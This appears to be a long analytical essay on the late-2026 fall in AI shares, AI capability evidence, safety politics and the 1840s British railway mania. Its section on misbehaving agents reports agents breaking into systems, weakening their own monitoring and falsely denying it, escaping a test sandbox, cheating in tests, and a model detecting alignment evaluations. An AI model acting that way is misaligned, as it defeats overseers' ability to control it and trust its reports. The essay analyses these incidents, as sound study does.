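Leicht expects policy on catastrophic risks to be among the policies that lose support, since it depends on people believing in rapid progress. It has few natural supporters in American politics, because the right dislikes regulation and the left associates predictions of rapid progress with Silicon Valley and distrusts them. He fears that populists would take over AI policy instead, and would dismiss the serious claims about AI while passing crude laws against it.

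He advises anyone who relied on the boom to keep quiet for a while after a crash and return when the conversation picks up. He thinks it would be a mistake for them to explain in public that they had predicted only a technical trend and not share prices, even if that was true. Todd would rather people say now that a crash is possible and avoid exaggerating what AI will do in the short term. Todd's approach seems better for anyone who still has time to follow it. People who disappear after a crash leave others to write the laws and confirm the suspicion that they had no answer.

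Like Leicht, Ellen expects ridicule. He says that when the economy is at its lowest point, people will laugh at talk of powerful AI and won't be persuaded by it. But he concludes that a crash is the best moment to restrict AI companies, because executives will be distracted and short of money, and journalists will turn on them. He wants to build a movement with people who dislike AI for other reasons, such as artists, environmentalists, privacy campaigners and families targeted by deepfakes. In an earlier post he called for limits on computing power, bans on scraping data, worker protections and product liability. He admitted that rules aimed at artificial general intelligence would be harder to pass, because the public would have stopped believing in it.

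Leicht and Ellen therefore make similar forecasts, but Leicht regards an anti-AI coalition as a threat to sensible policy, while Ellen regards it as the only force strong enough to stop the companies. How much such a coalition would reduce the danger depends largely on which restrictions it passed. A limit on computing power would slow dangerous systems whatever its supporters believed about extinction. Product liability would make companies more careful about ordinary harms, but it gives much weaker protection against a disaster after which nobody could sue.

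Ellen also considered waiting for a "warning shot", an AI accident bad enough to frighten people into acting. He preferred a crash because nobody can know when an accident will come, and because a convincing one would mean that AI was already very capable. But accidents came before a crash, and by September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a bill, still being negotiated in the Senate, that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Congress began drafting the bill without a crash, though a draft is much less than the enforceable limits Ellen wants.

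A post on the forum LessWrong asks instead whether politics could cause the crash. Its author thinks AI is probably not a bubble, because they see about even odds that AI able to take everyone's job will arrive this decade and make its owners extremely rich. But the author suspects that the industry might be financially fragile. Loans pay for growth, growth justifies new loans, and many investors expect a quick return, so one failure could bring down the rest. The collapse could start with a nervous investor, a strike, a legal challenge, or local resistance that cancels a data centre. Although it wouldn't stop the AI race, the author would welcome it because it could gain time.

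### What changed after the fall of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in the midterm elections chose several governors who had promised to pause data-centre construction. Two days later, the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.3 trillion in value. MacCarthy and Klaus say that AI shares had been falling for weeks before the vote because investors doubted the industry's revenue, but the voters were not reacting to the $2.3 trillion loss, which came later.

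Opposition to data centres had also grown while prices were still high. New York imposed a one-year pause in July, which worried the industry (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to do the same (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). That month, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused new grid approvals and state permits.

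The elections took this much further. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or already imposed a pause. Those states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, including 88.4 in Texas. Stock and Thornton (2026), in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity*, reported that voters also approved or were on track to approve 46 local measures that hold up construction, including at least 17 outright bans on large data centres.

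These figures overstate the likely slowdown. Developers have announced nearly seven times as much capacity as they are building, and the pledges mostly don't affect the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction. Reuters reported that analysts at the bank UBS estimated pauses could threaten about 30% of the new US capacity expected in 2028. In *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, Jamison (2026) expects developers to move to less suitable places and wait longer for electricity, which would make AI more expensive without ending the boom.

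There is little sign so far of the cheap computing power that Ellen's reader predicted. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that analysts were cutting their forecasts of AI spending in mid-November, but companies that rent out chips said they had customers lined up for years. MacCarthy (2026) considers the shortage of computing power temporary and expects a glut in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*. A slower build-out could make that glut smaller. One Wall Street veteran quoted by Ma (2026) in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* called the constraints on building "healthy for the durability of the AI boom".

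The pauses' supporters look a lot like the coalition Ellen hoped for, since most of them are worried about electricity, water and their own neighbourhoods. But such a coalition has limits. Amy Acton, the new governor-elect of Ohio, wants to halt data centres until they use union labour, pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy, but a developer that met those conditions could train any model it liked.

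In Washington, the loss of support that Leicht feared has not appeared. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that 78% of the congressional candidates who had won by 4 November supported regulating or restricting data centres. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) said that members of the new Congress wanted heavy-handed rules on AI itself, though any law would have to survive a presidential veto. Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), thinks the election result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Support for building AI has also held up in some places. In Brussels, CSDS's *The AI Storm* (2026) advised Europe to keep investing in AI even though the industry's finances were more uncertain than before.

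This is only a weak test of Leicht's forecast. The Democrats' victory explains the new interest in regulation more simply than any change in share prices does. Leicht also had in mind a crash that persuaded politicians AI was overrated, whereas in September the heads of the leading companies had told them it was advancing too fast.

Critics attacked safety advocates even without a crash. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of criticism that began in September, after Coxon's resignation and while AI shares were still close to their peak. The critics accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign, and Johnston found that industry insiders and political groups helped spread the accusation. Todd had expected advocates to look foolish because AI had disappointed investors, but these attacks came when AI looked stronger than ever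 and Congress was starting to listen.

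## How capable AI is, and what happened when its shares fell in late 2026

The autumn of 2026 provides a fairly direct test of step 3 of the five-step argument, that AI is much weaker than its makers claim. AI companies lost trillions of dollars in market value in the same weeks that their models solved some of the best-known problems in mathematics. If the fall was evidence that the technology was weak, investors should have sold at least partly because of things AI turned out to be unable to do.

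### Revenue against spending

AI revenue is growing fast but remains far below what the spending requires. In 2025, Kupperman estimated that AI companies needed revenue of $160 billion a year to cover just one year's data centres, then raised this to at least $320 billion. A reader of the article in Transformer replied that such sums were not outlandish. By the reader's count, direct sales of AI by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had grown from less than $10 billion a year to more than $30 billion during 2025. If they kept doubling every year, they would pass $160 billion in the first half of 2028 and $320 billion a year later.

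The reader admitted that later data centres need revenue of their own, which makes the shortfall much larger. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), and they now plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026. On Kupperman's later assumptions, the 2026 spending would need about $580 billion a year in revenue on top of the $320 billion, or $900 billion in total. Revenue that doubled every year would not reach that level until late 2030, when most of the chips from 2025 would be out of date. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because the reader's count leaves out indirect income such as the advertising that Meta sells with the help of AI, but it is still good evidence that companies have overbuilt.

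Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 and that the company lost $42 billion. Other estimates of its losses that year were a little over $5 billion, so much of the $42 billion was probably an accounting charge and not money spent. By autumn 2026, the company had reported two profitable quarters.

Anthropic's share price reflected expectations of much larger profits. On 19 November, the first day its shares traded, the company's market value was more than $1.3 trillion. If investors want a return of 10% a year and expect payouts to grow by 5% a year forever, Anthropic would have to pay them $65 billion next year to justify that valuation. If the payouts began six years from now, they would have to start at about $105 billion a year. Whether Anthropic can pay that much depends on its rivals' prices as well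 as on what its models can do.

### Productivity

The best-known evidence that AI disappoints at work is the study of programmers that Scherer cites, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks for which the developers could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

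That experiment was careful, but it tested the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. METR began a larger one later that year and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). With AI, developers from the first experiment now took 18% less time and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had refused to submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which left out some of the tasks where AI helped most.

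During 2026 some engineers reported much larger gains. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer led most of the work with a team's support, and the AI cost about $120,000. He estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. METR's first experiment gives reason to distrust programmers' estimates of how much time AI saves them, but his would have to be very far off for AI to have made no difference. Rewriting an existing program suits AI unusually well, though, because the old version shows what the new one should do.

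National statistics can't yet settle the question. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions that American productivity grew faster over the summer of 2026 than economists had expected. But Acemoglu's low estimate of 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years would add a little over a tenth of a percentage point a year. Productivity growth varies by much more than that from one quarter to the next, so one good quarter is as consistent with his estimate as with a much higher one.

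### What the best systems could do

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing whether AI can do the work that people are paid for. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in October 2025, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the company's previous model. The AI's work was still worse than the professional's on more than half of the projects, but the 2.5% score had been a poor guide to what AI could do 13 months later.

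Scherer's complaint about reliability has held up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Small error rates add up in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a ten-step job without a mistake only about 74% of the time. An employer might reasonably refuse to pay much for that agent, even though it rarely fails at any single step.

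AI also improved at research, which matters more for catastrophic risk than freelance work does. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to choose experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, while a separate coding agent ran them. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. It did not pose the problems itself, so this is still some way from running a research programme by itself.

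### Agents that misbehaved

The evidence on AI's dangers now includes actual incidents as well as arguments about future systems. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The most serious include the Hugging Face break-in and a breach of an Australian Medicare data portal. The Medicare breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

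Two later cases did less damage but are more relevant to whether people can control AI. OpenAI said on 20 October that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring meant to keep them safe, and that one had then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought the agents might have been too persistent in a "benign" way, but had no satisfying explanation.

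These cases support two of the three claims behind existential risk. The agents did things their makers did not intend, and the people in charge sometimes took months to notice. Someone who had given each claim a 50% chance, for a combined probability of 12.5%, might now raise the one about unintended goals and misuse to 70%, which would bring the combined probability to 17.5%.

The cases provide much less evidence about whether people could lose control for good. In each one, people eventually found out, stopped the agents and repaired the damage. Nothing shows that any of the agents had a lasting aim of its own, and several seem to have been trying too hard to finish an assigned task. The number 19 is also hard to interpret because it depends on how many agents OpenAI was running, how hard it looked for trouble and which cases it chose to publish.

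Controlled tests avoid some of these problems. The security company Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The gap suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating when they try.

Anthropic's results also improved. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test environment), Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so it is unclear how much of the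 improvement is real.

A person can find these incidents alarming and still think AI is a bubble, as the economist Dean Baker does. In *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026), he celebrates the fall in AI shares because he thinks the boom was sending money to the wrong places. He also takes seriously a lawsuit in which California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of developing a dangerous product without enough safeguards. He compares the company to a drunk driver who has had only minor accidents so far.

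### The fall in AI shares

Nvidia's market value peaked on 6 October at about $5.7 trillion. On the same day, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). The timing is probably a coincidence, but it means that the whole fall in Nvidia's shares came after one of the largest demonstrations of ability in AI's history.

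Investors sold most heavily on two days in November. On the 5th, the Nasdaq 100 lost $2.3 trillion, the broader Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, and the chipmaker AMD fell 17.3%. Stanciuc links the selling to the midterm votes against data centres. But the day before, when most of the results were known, the Dow Jones index rose 3%, its best performance after a midterm election since 1982. The Dow contains fewer AI companies, so its rise doesn't refute this explanation, but it does suggest that the votes were only part of the cause.

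Within about a week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal about affairs, one of them with an alleged Chinese spy. Anthropic listed its shares soon afterwards, on 19 November, at $83 each. They opened above $111, briefly reached $115.10 and closed just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). ABC News reported that the rest of the market fell that day on worries that the AI boom might be over (*How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026*, 2026).

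The next day was worse. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3%, Nvidia fell 14% and Anthropic fell 8.5% to $88.91, as Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Nvidia had by then lost 47.5% of its value, or more than $2.5 trillion, since 6 October. It had just reported strong earnings and raised its 2027 revenue forecast because of high demand for its chips.

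After trading closed that Friday, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and confirmed that all the steps were valid.

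Nvidia's shares rose 31% on Monday 23 November, reportedly because the company had unexpectedly given Huang his job back, and other AI shares rose too. On Tuesday AI shares fell even though much of the rest of the market rose, according to *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (Choe, 2026). Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price that afternoon, to a low of $76, before recovering to just above $79, according to *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026).

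On Wednesday 25 November the Nasdaq 100 entered a bear market, a fall of 20% from a recent peak, but apparently only for part of the day. A Bloomberg report relayed in 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026) said the index was down 4.7% during trading and had lost more than $8.5 trillion since early October. Six chip companies accounted for over 60% of the fall, and Nvidia alone for about 23%. The market recovered most of the day's losses by the close, and the Nasdaq Composite ended only 0.6% lower, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). If the Nasdaq 100 did about the same, it finished roughly 17% below its record.

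Shares then partly recovered. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,800 on 1 December. That was almost 10% above its close on 20 November and about 10% below its October record. Nvidia fell more than 3% on 2 December after lawmakers said Huang's explanations had not convinced them. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026), Nvidia led another fall on 4 December, when the Nasdaq 100 lost 2.6%.

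Anthropic recovered much faster than the rest:

| Date | Anthropic's share price |
| --- | --- |
| 19 November, offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, highest | $115.10 |
| 19 November, close | just over $97 |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 |
| 25 November, lowest | $73.85 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 |

The price on 3 December was a record and 64% above the low of eight days earlier, according to the figures in 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026). The price swings this much partly because few of the shares are on the market. Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its offering, about 7% of the company, so a modest change in demand can move the price a long way. Late on 3 December, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100 on the 21st. Funds that track the index will then have to buy the shares, as AAP's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO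 ride* (2026) points out, but the announcement came too late to explain the record.

### Whether AI had failed at anything

Journalists and analysts gave many reasons for the fall:

| Reported cause | Was it a failure of capability? |
| --- | --- |
| Huang's scandal and resignation | No |
| An investigation of Nvidia's accounting, and doubts about deals in which it helped to finance its customers | No, but some demand for chips may have been artificial |
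| The possible loss of Nvidia's sales to China | No |
| Votes against data centres | No |
| Tighter credit for AI companies | Possibly, if lenders doubted that AI would earn enough |
| Negative cash flow and doubts that AI spending could last | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Anthropic's disappointing first days as a public company | No |
| Inflation and new tariffs | No |

Nvidia's troubles were mostly about its conduct. Bomey cites a Reuters report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company's accounting. Baker says that Nvidia sold tens of billions of dollars of chips to Chinese front companies, and that the whole AI economy seems to have relied on questionable financing that Huang arranged. If he is right, part of the growth in chip sales was illusory. That would matter a great deal to shareholders, but it would not change what the chips can do.

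Nvidia's 31% rise on 23 November is the most telling price movement, because its chips were no more capable that Monday than they had been on Friday. Investors added well over half a trillion dollars to the company's value, reportedly because one man had returned to his job. News of the Riemann proof also came out that weekend and may have contributed. But if the proof had been the main reason, Anthropic's shares should have risen at least as much as Nvidia's, and they were trading below their offer price the next day.

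Inflation and interest rates played a smaller part than one might expect. Higher rates do hurt fast-growing companies most. If a share will pay $5 next year and its payouts grow by 8% a year, raising the required return from 10% to 10.25% cuts its value from $250 to about $222. With growth of 5%, its value falls only from $100 to about $95. The interest rate on ten-year American government bonds rose by about a quarter of a point, from 4.84% on 5 November to 5.08% on 2 December, the figure in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). But it fell on 5 November, and bond yields fell again on the 25th, when AI shares were dropping. Betz (2026), in *Stocks tumble as AI sell-off deepens, Fed's preferred inflation gauge rises*, mentions new inflation figures and tariff plans alongside the selling on the 25th. These would have affected companies of every kind.

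A critic of AI can make a reasonable case from the remaining explanations, credit and doubts about spending. Investors saw that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were spending more cash than they took in. Oracle's bonds had fallen so far that they yielded as much as junk bonds, according to Baker. If AI could already replace most office workers, customers would presumably be paying enough to cover the spending. So the fall reflects a judgement that AI isn't earning enough, and unreliable models are one likely reason for that. But investors had known the models were unreliable for at least a year. In October and November, the news about AI's abilities was positive, and no test result or failed product made the unreliability look worse.

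The fall in Anthropic's shares below their offer price also has simple explanations. The fund manager Peter Anderson told Reuters, in a remark Tangermann quotes, that the shares were probably overpriced when they came to market, as most new shares are. Fiona Cincotta of the brokerage StoneX said that a slowdown in building data centres could slow Anthropic's development and so reduce its future revenue. In her account, weaker AI is a possible result of low spending, not its cause. Tangermann also mentions Huang's support for open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines without paying Anthropic. Because these models are good, they would hurt Anthropic's profits.

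### Why the Riemann proof did not lift the market

According to Alpöge's letter announcing the proof, the most general version of the result dates from 16 November, three days before Anthropic's shares were listed. The shares sold for $97 on the 19th, when buyers presumably knew nothing about the result, and had fallen to $79 by the 24th, four days after people could first read about it.

Gary Marcus gave his explanation on 22 November, before the market had reopened. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but says it will not generalise to much that customers pay for. He gives three main reasons. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the AI for months. Claude relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written over many years.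 Lean can check a proof with certainty, but almost nothing in medicine, business or robotics can be checked that way. He quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the problem "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better". He compares the result to IBM's Deep Blue computer beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which astonished people but had little other effect.

This is a convincing account of the share price, at least for the first few days. A proof has no customers, and the share price of a company that loses money depends on them. The later record of $121.04 makes the account less certain. The Nasdaq Composite rose by less than 5% between 25 November and 2 December, so something particular to Anthropic must have driven most of the gain in its shares. Investors may have needed a week to decide what the proof was worth. They may also have been reacting to Amodei's second essay,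 which came out on 30 November, when the shares rose about 16%. Prices alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

Marcus's account of what the AI contributed is more open to dispute. The announcement says that Alpöge chose the approach and set up a simpler problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. This supports Marcus's claim that the model did not do it alone. But a model that needs a brilliant partner to choose the direction and then outpaces him is much more advanced than Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

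Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he called the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", because people had been naming it as a warning sign for three decades. Since it had been chosen in advance, sceptics could not say, as they could earlier in 2026, that AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He thought the methods should make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including making better AI.

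He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so nobody would be in immediate danger, but the same production line might be able to reach that level. With this comparison, he assumes part of what he is trying to show. Physicists know that the equipment that enriches uranium to 15% can enrich it to 90%, but nobody knows whether the methods that produced this proof can produce an AI that escapes human control.

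Mowshowitz was more interested in how badly people had predicted the solution. Just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected one around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s. He admits that this is slightly unfair to them, since many don't keep their predictions up to date. Claude itself had put the chance of a solution within 40 days at 0.05%, and had called any answer above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz also thinks people can overcorrect. He called it an overreaction when the odds in one prediction market that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 jumped from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. The missed forecast is good evidence that people's expectations about AI and mathematics were too low, and weaker evidence that their other expectations are too. He also wrote, in a heading in his post, that the market does not care.

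Marcus and Yudkowsky both think AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they disagree about how many important tasks are like that. Marcus points out that computers mostly can't check contracts, tax returns or medical diagnoses, which is a good reason to doubt the revenue forecasts. But a computer can check whether an attempt to hack a system worked. It can also check parts of AI research, since a developer can measure whether a new training method produces a better model. TasteVal suggests that AI is already good at choosing which methods to try. If AI gets much better at hacking and AI research but remains mediocre at office work, investors could lose most of their money while the danger grows.

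## The British railway mania of the 1840s

In the 1840s British investors paid far too much for a technology that went on to transform the country. Railway shares doubled in price in under three years and then lost two thirds of their value, while builders tripled the length of line in service. The episode is old enough that we can compare what investors, promoters and critics expected with what happened.

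### Buying a railway in instalments

The first modern passenger railway, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. Anyone who wanted to build another needed Parliament's approval, mainly because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) describes the process. Promoters published a prospectus and allotted shares to applicants, who paid a 10% deposit. By the end of November, the promoters had to give Parliament detailed plans and a contract in which named investors promised three quarters of the capital. Parliament then considered the scheme in its next session.

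Investors paid part of a share's price up front and the rest later, whenever the company made a "call" for money to continue building. *Leveraging the British Railway Mania* (Campbell, 2010) argues that this arrangement magnified gains and losses. Suppose a share costs £20 in all and its owner has paid £2. If a fully paid share in the same line rises by 10%, to £22, the part-paid share should rise from £2 to £4, because its owner still owes £18. The 10% rise doubles the investor's money, but a 10% fall would wipe it out, and the company could still demand the £18. At the peak, almost 200 new railways had shares on the market, but investors had paid in only enough to build about 20.

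A Railway Board advised Parliament on which lines would make a sensible national network. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) reports that Parliament ignored more than a third of the Board's recommendations. The Board closed in July 1845, and by the end of that November promoters had submitted 562 new schemes.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, has studied the mania more closely than almost anyone. The figures below come from Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*:

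| Year | Miles Parliament approved | Miles open at year end | Railway investment | Share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 | £4.8 million | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | £5.0 million | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | £13.1 million | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | £30.0 million | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | £43.9 million | 7.3% |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | £33.1 million | 5.7% |
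| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | £13.1 million | 2.5% |

Campbell and Turner use a different estimate of railway investment in 1847, 6.7% of GDP. Five American companies may spend $828 billion in 2026, which is less than 3% of American GDP, so the AI boom would have to more than double as a share of GDP to match either estimate.

Share prices peaked on 8 August 1845 and stayed close to that level for two months. By the end of November they had fallen 18%, and by April 1850 they were 66% below the peak. Most of the building happened while prices were falling, because companies that had already spent so much preferred to finish their lines and earn something. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that had originally cost £50 each, rose to £120, and had dropped to £20 by late 1849.

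In Campbell and Turner's records of who subscribed to new lines, merchants supplied 30.7% of the capital, while women and clergymen, whom satirists mocked, supplied 1.2%. About a quarter of all members of Parliament invested. These records do not support blaming the mania on gullible amateurs.

### Forecasts that had worked before

Investors in the 1840s could look back on a smaller railway mania in the mid-1830s that had turned out well. It ended in a financial panic in 1837, which for several years seemed to confirm the sceptics' view that railways couldn't be profitable. But builders finished nearly all the lines, and by 1844 the established railways looked like a good investment. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls this earlier boom "wildly speculative" and also profitable for investors.

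To forecast revenue, promoters hired "traffic takers", who counted the passengers and goods already travelling along a route, assumed that a railway would double the number of coach passengers, and multiplied by the expected fares. This method worked well in the 1830s, partly because its errors cancelled out. On six lines planned in 1836, revenue in 1843 came to 80% of the forecast, and Odlyzko thinks that by 1845 the forecasts were within 5% or 10% of actual revenue. But the lines had cost twice as much as planned, so in 1843 they returned 4.5% on capital instead of the promised 10.3%.

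By the time of the larger mania, almost everyone believed that traffic on the early lines had far exceeded the forecasts. This was false, but it led investors to treat new forecasts as too cautious. Promoters of the new lines officially promised returns of about 7% a year, and investors hoped for 10%.

Odlyzko argues that simple arithmetic would have exposed the problem. Investors expected to have put as much as £400 million into railways by about 1850. To return 10%, or £40 million a year, the railways would have to collect £60 million if running costs took a third of revenue. In 1845 they collected £6 million. Judging by tax records, people travelled about 358 million miles by stage-coach in 1834. If railways doubled that and charged two pence a mile (at 240 pence to the pound), a network that replaced almost every coach would collect about £6 million a year from passengers. In 1850 passengers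 paid £6.5 million. Goods traffic brought in about as much again, leaving the railways far short of £60 million.

Three problems then combined to reduce returns. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, running costs took about half of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30% to 40% lower than expected. For example, a line expected to cost £1 million and collect £117,000 a year would earn £70,000 after running costs of 40% of revenue, a return of 7%. If revenue were 35% lower and running costs took half of it, the line would earn only £38,000 on a cost of £1.5 million, a return of 2.5%. Dividends across the industry fell similarly, from 7.0% of invested capital in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850.

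Competition was one reason for the low revenue. Campbell and Turner worked out the shortest route between every pair of stations in Britain, then removed each stretch of line in turn to see whether passengers could still get through by another route. In 1843, 67% of stretches had no alternative, but by 1850 only 29% had none. Passenger numbers rose by 180% during the 1840s, while passenger revenue rose by only 109%. Campbell and Turner compare the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company that refused to expand would have lost traffic to rivals that expanded. AI companies describe their own race in similar terms.

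Not everyone accepts that this was a bubble. Campbell has argued in another paper that dividends, growth and risk explain the differences between share prices in every week he studied, and that investors valued railways no differently from other companies. That is decent evidence against the idea that investors were irrational. But it shows only that prices were consistent with what people knew and expected at the time, and Odlyzko argues that those expectations were impossible to meet.

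Most critics also missed the problem, because they assumed that the railways would be profitable once they opened. From July 1845 The Times warned loudly that Britain couldn't find enough money to build all the new lines. Supporters replied that the country had spent more than £100 million a year fighting Napoleon, when it was poorer. Odlyzko thinks the critics' warnings may even have encouraged investment, presumably because investors thought they could wait out a temporary shortage of money. The critics were right that investors would suffer, but their argument was bad, and investors who saw its flaws felt safer than they should have.

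### What the railways were worth to everyone else

Promoters were right that railways would transform Britain but wrong about when. Enthusiasts expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by 1850 or 1851, but it took until the early 1920s to reach about 24,000 miles. In 1845 the writer William Aytoun published a satire about swindlers who promote a worthless line through an empty Highland glen. By 1894 the valley that readers thought he had in mind had two railways.

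The need was real. Before railways, coal could cost twice as much a dozen miles from the mine as it did at the pit, even where the roads were good. But economic historians disagree about how much richer railways made the country. Their usual measure is the "social saving":

social saving = traffic × (cost without railways − cost by rail)

The estimated saving from railways depends heavily on what people would have used instead. In the 1960s the American economist Robert Fogel argued that canals and wagons could have done most of what American railways did, and that the saving on freight in 1890 was less than 5% of national income. For England and Wales in 1865, Gary Hawke estimated the saving at roughly 6% to 11%, depending mainly on how much passengers valued comfort. Tim Leunig later included the value of the time passengers saved, and estimated that the saving on passenger travel alone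 had reached about 14% of national income by 1912.

The measure overstates the benefit because people would have made fewer journeys at the higher price, but it also leaves out the new industries and towns that grew up around the lines. Even so, Hawke's low figure is much larger than what investors received. His 6% applied to Britain's national income in 1860 is about £46 million a year. The railways collected £26.4 million that year, and if running costs took half, investors shared about £13 million. Most of the benefit went to passengers and customers, as Nordhaus would have predicted.

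Scholars also disagree about whether the mania was a good way to get a railway network. *Democratising Speculation* (2020), a chapter of William Quinn and John Turner's book *Boom and Bust*, concludes that it was "much too wasteful to be considered useful", since a planned network could have avoided so many competing lines. Odlyzko (2016) agrees that the process was wasteful but thinks central planning would probably have done worse, because most experts in the 1840s misunderstood what railways were for.

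### Which warnings came true

Some of the most famous warnings about railways are probably inventions. People often quote Dionysius Lardner, a popular science writer of the time, as saying that passengers on fast trains would suffocate. Nobody seems to have found the remark in his writings, and it would have been odd for a strong supporter of steam power. In another story, Bavarian doctors warned in the 1830s that the speed of trains would cause brain disease, but no document from the time supports it. Such stories make past critics look sillier than they were, which makes it easier to dismiss critics now.

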